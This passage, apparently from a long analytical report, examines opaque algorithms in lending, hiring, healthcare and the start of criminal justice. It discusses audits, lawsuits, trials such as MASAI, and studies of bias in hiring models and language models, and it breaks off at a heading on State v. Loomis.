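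The bank does most of this checking itself. The guidance asks for experts independent enough to challenge the model, but this is still verification by the system's user, not an audit. The guidance also has little direct force. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than \$30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning but excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content.

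The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promises a public request for information on banks' use of AI. Sexton, citing Reuters, reports in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (2026) that the OCC and the Federal Reserve are already asking banks hard questions about their use of AI. But the advocacy group Better Markets complains that the OCC's framework fails to address algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

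### Whether lenders need opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and regulators could avoid the problem of explaining opaque models if lenders used interpretable ones. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Rudin contends that on structured data with meaningful variables, such as credit records, a carefully built interpretable model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one.

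Rudin's explanation is that many different models usually reach nearly the same accuracy on such data, because whether someone repays depends partly on illness, divorce and redundancy, which no application form records. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one. She also objects to post-hoc explanations that imitate the original model with a simpler one. An imitation that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong about the original's decision for one applicant in ten, and if it agreed every time, the lender could use it instead of the original. Shapley values partly escape this objection because they add up exactly to the model's output, but the lender must still choose the baseline.

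In a 2018 contest, FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, released records of about 10,000 home-equity credit lines and asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model that scored groups of related facts and combined the scores. It was about as accurate as the neural networks the team compared it with. The team did not win the main prize, but FICO gave it a separate award.

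The contest is good evidence that lenders should try a simple model first, but it covers one small dataset. FICO's experts had already condensed the raw records into 23 variables, one of which was a consolidated risk score, so some of the complexity may have been hidden in that input. Millions of loans would give a complex model more data from which to learn unusual combinations. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on millions of American mortgages and found that a model built from many decision trees predicted default better than a standard statistical model. But the tree-based model was less likely to lower the risk estimates of Black and Hispanic borrowers than those of white borrowers.

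Lenders have made larger gains by changing the data as well as the model. In 2019 the CFPB published a comparison by Upstart, an online lender that considers education and work history. Upstart's model would have approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16 percent lower. Because the model and the data changed together, the comparison cannot show that the gains required an opaque model.

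*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) examined some 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay later. It measured how often a score ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid. A credit agency's score did so 68.3 percent of the time. A score based on simple traces, such as the customer's device and email provider, did so 69.6 percent of the time, and combining the two raised the figure to 73.6 percent. The researchers obtained this improvement with logistic regression, a standard statistical method whose weights a person can read. There is still a risk that a customer's device may stand in for income or age, but a readable model makes such a proxy easier to find.

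Most of the opacity in lending therefore looks like a choice. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet kept their weights secret for commercial reasons, and models that people can follow can capture much of the gain from new data. Some lenders probably give up a little accuracy by using a simple model. For the lender with 10,000 loans, cutting the default rate by even a tenth of a percentage point is worth \$60,000. The lender keeps that money while applicants get worse explanations, so the lender's choice of an opaque model does not show that the accuracy was worth it for everyone.

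### Replacing a score that everyone uses

A bank can replace its own model fairly easily. It can run the new model beside the old one for a year, compare their estimates and keep a simple scorecard as a fallback. A score that many institutions share is much harder to replace, because its value depends on others using it. Mortgage investors know how loans to people with a score of 700 have performed. A new score may predict default better, but investors cannot price loans by it until someone has calculated it for past borrowers.

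Replacing a credit score can be slow, as American mortgages show. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy many of the country's home loans, relied on an old version of the FICO score for about two decades. Their regulator approved two newer scores in October 2022 but planned a transition of several years because lenders, insurers and investors had to change their systems. In July 2025, the regulator announced that lenders could choose one of them, VantageScore 4.0.

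Opacity did not cause this dependence. A score with a fully published formula would be just as hard to replace, so an agency can make its score clearer without giving up its place in the market. In 2025, SCHUFA announced a new score based on 12 criteria, with points that consumers can look up and add together themselves.

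## Hiring: screening that applicants and auditors cannot see

American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit, but employers generally have no such duty to rejected candidates. Hiring therefore shows how opaque screening develops when employers don't have to explain individual decisions.

### One application, from upload to rejection

Suppose a woman applies to manage a warehouse. Parsing software turns her résumé into fields such as job titles, dates and skills, but it may misread an unusual layout and record eight years of experience as two. A model scores her on those fields, on a test, or on both. The software then ranks the applicants or divides them at a cut-off. A recruiter reads from the top, and the applicants the recruiter doesn't reach get a standard email.

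*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examined a scoring stage of this kind using 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which went through one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model converted their play into a score between 0 and 1 and recommended anyone above 0.5. It turned down about 42 percent of applications, which recruiters were then unlikely to consider further.

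The parties typically see different parts of the process:

| Step | Applicant | Employer | Vendor | Outside bias auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Sometimes the extracted fields | The extracted fields | The fields and the code | Usually nothing |
| Scoring | Nothing | A score or recommendation | The model, its inputs and the score | Totals by sex and race |
| Ranking | Nothing | The list and the cut-off | The list, if it runs the system | Usually nothing |
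| Rejection | A standard email | Who was hired and how they did | Seldom what happened next | Totals by sex and race |

If the form showed the warehouse applicant the entry, she could correct it from two years to eight within a minute. The recruiter sees the entry but has no reason to doubt it.

### Why employers keep the filter

Each position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average. At three minutes each, one recruiter would need three full working weeks to read them. After the software rejected 42 percent, about 1,400 would still be left, so an employer that starts screening applicants also has a reason to rank those who remain.

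Those figures predate AI-written applications. A language model can now tailor a résumé and covering letter to a vacancy in seconds, so applying takes almost no effort. LinkedIn reported in mid-2025 that it was handling about 11,000 applications a minute, about 45 percent more than a year earlier. The same increase in applications for an average pymetrics position would add 54 hours of reading. Recruiters also learn less from a polished letter than they used to, because weak candidates can send one too. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a 2025 British survey in which 62 percent of companies used AI for hiring.

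The number of applications makes employers dependent on automated screening even if their recruiters have lost no skill. An employer that wanted to stop using it could close a vacancy after 200 applications, or read a random 200 in ten hours. Either would exclude good candidates without anyone reading their applications, which is a real drawback, but the screening software may already be doing the same.

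### Whether a high score predicts good work

The problem of selective labels is worse in hiring than in lending. An employer that hires ten of 2,404 applicants learns how 0.4 percent of them perform, whereas a bank may approve more than half its applicants and can see clearly whether each borrower repays. Job performance takes months to judge, and often the only record of it is a manager's opinion.

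The way a vendor trains its model can make this harder still. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in a role as its examples of success, and compared them with random profiles from its database rather than with people who had done the job badly. A model trained like this learns to distinguish an employer's present staff from everyone else. It may find good candidates if the staff are good because they process information quickly, but if they resemble one another because the same manager picked them all, it will learn that manager's preferences. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the game scores predicted performance.

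Some invalid assessments are easy to expose. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. She didn't need access to the model to see the error because she already knew the right answer. When a tool predicts whether an applicant will be a good warehouse manager, no one knows the right answer in advance. An employer could test the predictions by hiring a few low scorers at random and comparing them with the other hires, but a bad hire costs far more than most bad loans.

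### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit centres on the impact ratio. If $s_g$ is the share of group $g$ that the tool selects, then

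$$\text{impact ratio of } g = \frac{s_g}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

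Few employers published anything at first. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two firms can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each firm decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 firms that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said it did not apply to them.

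Publication also carries a legal risk, because a published impact ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected fell below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market did worse, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private.

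The New York State Comptroller reviewed two years of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and operators misdirected 75 percent of the calls.

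The city accepted most of the recommendations. But Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found. Their firm sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though that does not make their account of the refusals less credible.

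### What a published audit leaves out

Even an employer that complies fully may reveal little. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 83 percent were missing the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose another 50 people in their example had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If the tool selected them all, women would be selected at a higher rate than men.

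Under extreme assumptions of this kind, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, 28 percent were below 0.8. The second assumption is more plausible, but nothing in the audits confirms it.

The law also lets auditors pool different jobs and even different employers. Pooling can hide a disparity, as in this invented example:

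| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | **0.60** |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.82 |

Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds. Across all its positions, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed the positions separately, about one in ten of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received roughly a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

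For tools that produce scores, auditors report how many people in each group score above the median, although employers choose their own cut-offs. Auditors may use test data when real data are scarce. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose applicant scores came from a random number generator, so those audits did not measure the tools at all.

The law does not require audits to cover age or disability, or to test whether the tool predicts good work. A tool that selected applicants at random would therefore have excellent impact ratios.

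### What lawsuits and state laws might open

Courts can compel disclosures that auditors cannot. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). Whether an applicant can sue the vendor matters because no single employer would see a pattern across 100 applications.

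In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let applicants aged 40 and over pursue age discrimination claims together in May 2025. That July it ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features. The list could show which customers used the software, but not how it scored applicants.

Workday later argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing, the judge called this argument "odd" and said it might expose the company to the laws of every state and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June 2026 the court ruled that the case could go forward, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Such a ruling decides only that the alleged conduct could break the law if the allegations are true. It does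 not establish that the software discriminates or make the scoring model public.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* could do more for individual applicants. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, the case tests whether an AI vendor's score counts as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a question still open at the start of October. The Act lets Americans see and dispute the information that reporting agencies hold on them, and it requires employers to give applicants a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. If the Act covers hiring scores, the warehouse applicant would have a chance to find the parser's mistake, but she would still not learn whether the score predicted anything.

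State rules are uneven. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which preserves evidence for later cases. SB 947, a California bill on firing and discipline, was awaiting the governor's decision at the end of September 2026. Colorado's amended AI law, which also covers lending, does not apply until 1 January 2027. Illinois has required notice of AI use in employment decisions since January 2026 and forbids discriminatory uses, according to the National Law Review (2026). Federal policy is moving the other way, as it has in lending. Mills reports a June 2026 memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination.

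### Whether human recruiters are any better

Employers and vendors reply that human screening is opaque and biased too. The evidence supports them on bias. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries that found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination, with little change over time. As for opacity, no law makes employers publish impact ratios for their recruiters.

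Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of experiment on language models. They used about 6,000 real job advertisements and gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points among employers in an earlier American study. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

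The result depends on what the model is asked, however. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model estimated about 1 to 3 percent more for the men. Part of the gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, but in some models the name, title and pronouns alone were enough to produce a gap. Several of the models are now old, but an auditor who checked only interview decisions could still miss a gap in pay. Keita and colleagues also cite work in which adding realistic context to a prompt produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions to avoid bias.

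Hiring software can be much easier to test than the recruiter it replaces. A model can cheaply reconsider 24,024 pairs of candidates with the names changed and no memory of its first answers, which no recruiter could do. But testers need access to the software. Gao and colleagues tested general-purpose models that anyone can rent, whereas an employer's tool may add its own instructions, parser and cut-offs to such a model. None of these experiments tested whether the models chose people who would do the job well.

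### When many employers use the same model

Human recruiters at different firms also make different mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment with 83,000 applications to large American companies and found that rejections by different employers were almost statistically independent. Rejections at pymetrics were not independent, since 4 percent of the people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten, more than chance would produce.

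Forty-two of the vendor's models screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company would also be rejected by any other that used the same model. The vendor also stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant throughout that period.

Bommasani and colleagues then ran every applicant through every model. At least one model recommended each applicant. But under more realistic application patterns, people needed to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Applicants who respond by applying more widely add to the volume of applications that led employers to screen.

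Models from different companies can also reject the same candidates. Bone and colleagues gave ten language models a vacancy and two candidates and asked which one to interview. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other candidate. Random choices would exclude about 1 percent of candidates. The models excluded 5.6 percent in their raw form and 17.3 percent after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

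Most of the increase occurred because the post-trained models paid more attention to skills and experience, as employers want, and therefore agreed about which applicants were stronger. But the training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The final versions excluded 20.1 percent of candidates in the older group and 14.5 percent in the younger one. This age gap was the main source of inequality in the experiment, and an audit under Local Law 144 would not cover it.

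Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that more people are excluded when firms share a model. If three candidates compete for two jobs, one goes without whether the firms use the same ranking or different ones. A firm that loses its first choice will take its second, so a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove in one shared algorithm than in many interacting ones.

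Hedden and Raghavan are right about the number of jobs, and the pymetrics study counted recommendations, not jobs. But their argument leaves open whether the same person loses out in every search, which would be worse for that person than occasional bad luck. They accept a different objection, that several equally good algorithms together hold more information than one, and that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over those it has little information about.

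When firms share a screening model, they also lose a way to check it, because if no firm hires the people it rejects, nobody learns which rejections were mistakes. The same problem arises when a bank replaces a dozen loan officers with one model.

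## Healthcare: outcomes that can be checked but often are not

Selective labels are a smaller problem in medicine than in lending or hiring, because a patient's disease usually comes to light even if a doctor wrongly sends the patient home. An applicant whom every employer rejects never gets to show how well she would have done the job. Doctors can confirm many diagnoses with a biopsy, a blood test or a few months' wait, and they have long used trials to judge drugs whose workings nobody could explain. Relying on an opaque system should therefore be easiest to justify in medicine, provided that somebody has checked the system's results.

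### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two ways of reading their scans between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

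The researchers excluded 19 women, which left 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
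| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the tumours that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out a 20 percent rise in interval cancers. The rate was 12 percent lower in the AI group, with a margin of error from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. AI-supported reading therefore passed, but the apparent fall in interval cancers could be due to chance.

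The rise in sensitivity also needs some care. If $D$ is the number of cancers found at screening and $I$ the number of interval cancers, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{D}{D+I}$$

The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be tumours that the next screening would have caught a year or two later, when treatment might have been harder. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused any harm, but the formula counts both kinds as successes.

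Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It is encouraging that the additional cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers. The next round of screening could help show whether the additional cancers were overdiagnosed, because if the software simply found them earlier, fewer cancers should appear in that round.

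How much AI helps also depends on what it is added to. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective trials. Detection rose by 29 percent in MASAI, 4 percent in the Stockholm trial, where software replaced one of two radiologists, and 14 percent in a Korean trial, where it assisted a single reader. The review calculates a combined estimate but advises against using it, because the three trials were designed to answer different questions.

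MASAI provides some of the best evidence on medical AI, but it tested version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5 and 45.0 percent, so the update was no better at identifying the tumours that screening had missed. A hospital that installs the new version but keeps the rule about which scans need two readers is using a combination that MASAI did not test.

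The trial's follow-up ended in December 2025, more than four years after the first woman joined. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says there is "a rather low bar to get started", since in principle a hospital only has to connect the software to its existing systems.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Diagnosing a patient is a broader task than reading a mammogram, because the doctor also has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that does this by having a language model play a panel of doctors who debate each step. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.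 Physicians did so in 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model answers from the full case file. If the patient never had the test, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

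Language models therefore answered as the patient, produced some of the test results and marked the diagnoses. Checks on this work were fairly reassuring. Physicians reviewed 508 of the simulated answers and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but none of the eight gave away the diagnosis. When physicians and the marking model disagreed about a diagnosis, the model had usually been too strict.

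The choice of patients is a more serious limit. Every patient in the journal's cases had a condition that was eventually diagnosed. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who visit a clinic have a serious illness. A system that recognises 83 percent of them finds about eight. If it also wrongly suspects serious illness in 5 percent of the others, it sends about 50 healthy people for tests they do not need, and the 83 percent figure does not count these errors. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they are also simulations, so they cannot show how the system affects patients' health.

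The comparison was also with general physicians working alone. In a hospital, they would refer many of these patients to specialists.

Results from real patients so far show a smaller advantage. In one evaluation, OpenAI's older model o1 identified the correct diagnosis at triage for 67 percent of 76 emergency patients, compared with 55 and 50 percent for two attending physicians. The model was correct for about nine more patients than the better physician. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, that all 76 patients came from a single elite academic hospital.

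Doctors who use an accurate model do not automatically become as accurate as the model. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A hospital that intends to keep its doctors in charge needs to test them together with the software.

Microsoft's next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston of how well MAI-DxO sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. Microsoft has given no start date.

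### The sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics quickly. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, offered them a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did so in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They took the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and compared them with the records of who had developed sepsis. The rates that Sánchez quotes from the study imply the following picture for every 1,000 stays:

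| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 22 | 159 |
| Model raised no alert | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. It ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss and the 76 to 83 percent that Epic had reported. Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. Only 7 percent of the patients with sepsis were people the model flagged and doctors had failed to treat in time.

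Thousands of doctors had used the model without discovering this. A doctor sees one alert at a time and can't learn from a false one how many patients with sepsis set off no alert. Finding that out required counting cases across the whole hospital, which even a small hospital could have done. With 3,000 stays a year, it would see about 200 cases of sepsis, enough to measure the share the model caught to within about seven percentage points.

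Epic revised the model in 2022. According to STAT's reporting that October, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### The care programme that measured cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found racial bias in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs well, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have exposed the bias.

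The researchers had the algorithm's scores for 49,618 patients at an academic hospital and those patients' medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get, so they could compare how ill patients with the same score were. At the score that put patients forward for the programme automatically, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated them as needing less help. In a simulation that gave places to the sicker patients, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

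Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In a test on existing data, it cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. The test does not show how many health systems later used the corrected version.

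The sepsis model predicted sepsis poorly, whereas the care algorithm predicted cost well when it should have predicted need. It would therefore have passed an audit that used the vendor's target as the standard. To fix it, someone had to know that "need" meant "cost" and have health records for comparison, but nobody had to inspect the calculation itself.

### What hospitals test and regulators require

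Hospitals have become more likely to check such tools since then, though many still do not. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from their medical records software supplier. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 percent had tested them for bias. Hospitals with stronger finances were more likely to test. The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and could count a single quick comparison as a test.

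Federal regulation seldom requires makers of AI medical devices to run a randomised trial like MASAI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of these devices through a procedure in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker must supply evidence of performance, but this often comes from stored scans or records. The agency can also approve a plan for future updates in advance, so the maker does not have to file a new application for each one, and hospitals have to find out for themselves how an update performs on their patients.

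Some software escapes device regulation altogether. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises doctors is not a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. This should mean stricter treatment for opaque tools than for clear ones, yet Epic's sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach further, saying it would not enforce the device rules against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation.

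### When an insurer refuses to pay

A poor diagnostic tool's errors eventually show up in patients' illnesses, but an insurer's coverage algorithm can affect the record that people would use to check it. At UnitedHealth, managers pressed staff to keep rehabilitation stays close to nH Predict's predictions. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days and the insurer stops paying on day 17. Most patients cannot afford to stay longer, so the record shows a 17-day stay and the prediction looks accurate whether or not the patient had recovered. To check whether patients had recovered, UnitedHealth would have to look at outcomes that the refusal to pay did not determine, such as how many patients soon fell or returned to hospital.

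Patients are in an even worse position. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask for the scan and take it to another doctor, but a refusal letter does not include the algorithm's prediction or the past cases it was based on.

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used AI to deny coverage. The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, is named after a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. After UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation, his family paid for about a year of care until he died. Payerchin reported at the time, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the claim could cover thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth says the AI tool is a guide for planning care and does not decide coverage.

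In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims that the company had broken its contract with patients and its duty of good faith. Those two claims led to the March 2026 order to produce internal documents. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, described the case as still under way on 29 September. The court had not yet decided whether UnitedHealth let the tool override doctors' judgement.

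Potter was responding to a viral post claiming that the tool had a 90 percent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and patients appealed only a few. If 20 of every 10,000 refusals went to appeal and 18 were reversed, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2 percent to nearly 100 percent. Independent doctors could estimate it to within about six percentage points by reviewing a random 300 of the refusals. The documents the plaintiffs now have may make such a review possible, three years after the suit began.

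### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying to build in checks from the start. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and doctors review less of its work as the number of patients grows.

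| Patients | What a doctor does | Highest error rate still possible if the doctors find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the 3/n rule and assumes that the doctors catch every mistake. That assumption is optimistic, particularly at first, when they see the system's choice before making up their own minds. Approval also shows only that a doctor finds the prescription acceptable. A photograph could often show whether it worked, but acne treatments usually take several weeks to have an effect. Because the stages depend on the number of patients, a popular service could get through its first 100 before anyone knew how the earliest of them had fared.

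The middle stage gives better evidence about the system itself because patients receive its prescriptions before anyone has corrected them. However, a mistake may reach a patient before a doctor sees it. That risk seems reasonable with mild creams and a short list, but it would be much harder to defend for heart medicines.

Weekly sampling is better suited to noticing when a system that used to work gets worse. Even so, if doctors checked 20 decisions a week and an update introduced an error in one case in 100, they would have only about a 55 percent chance of seeing an example within four weeks. They would do better to return to full review for a while after each update and to check more of the cases where a mistake would matter most, such as those of pregnant patients. Patients whose skin gets worse can still see an ordinary doctor, so little would be lost if Utah ended the pilot tomorrow.

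## Criminal justice: evidence and risk scores that defendants cannot test

Criminal defendants in the United States, unlike patients diagnosed with the help of software, have constitutional rights to challenge what is used against them. The Sixth Amendment lets them confront the witnesses against them, and due process lets them dispute the information a judge uses to sentence them. But a lawyer cannot cross-examine a program the way she could ask an eyewitness how far away he was standing and whether it was dark.

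Mistakes are also harder to discover than in medicine, because no later symptom shows that a court convicted an innocent person. If a judge imprisons someone because of a high risk score, nobody can observe whether he would have stayed out of trouble if released, so this problem of selective labels hides any error. Well over 90 percent of American convictions come from guilty pleas, so most evidence is never tested at trial.

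### The score in State v. Loomis

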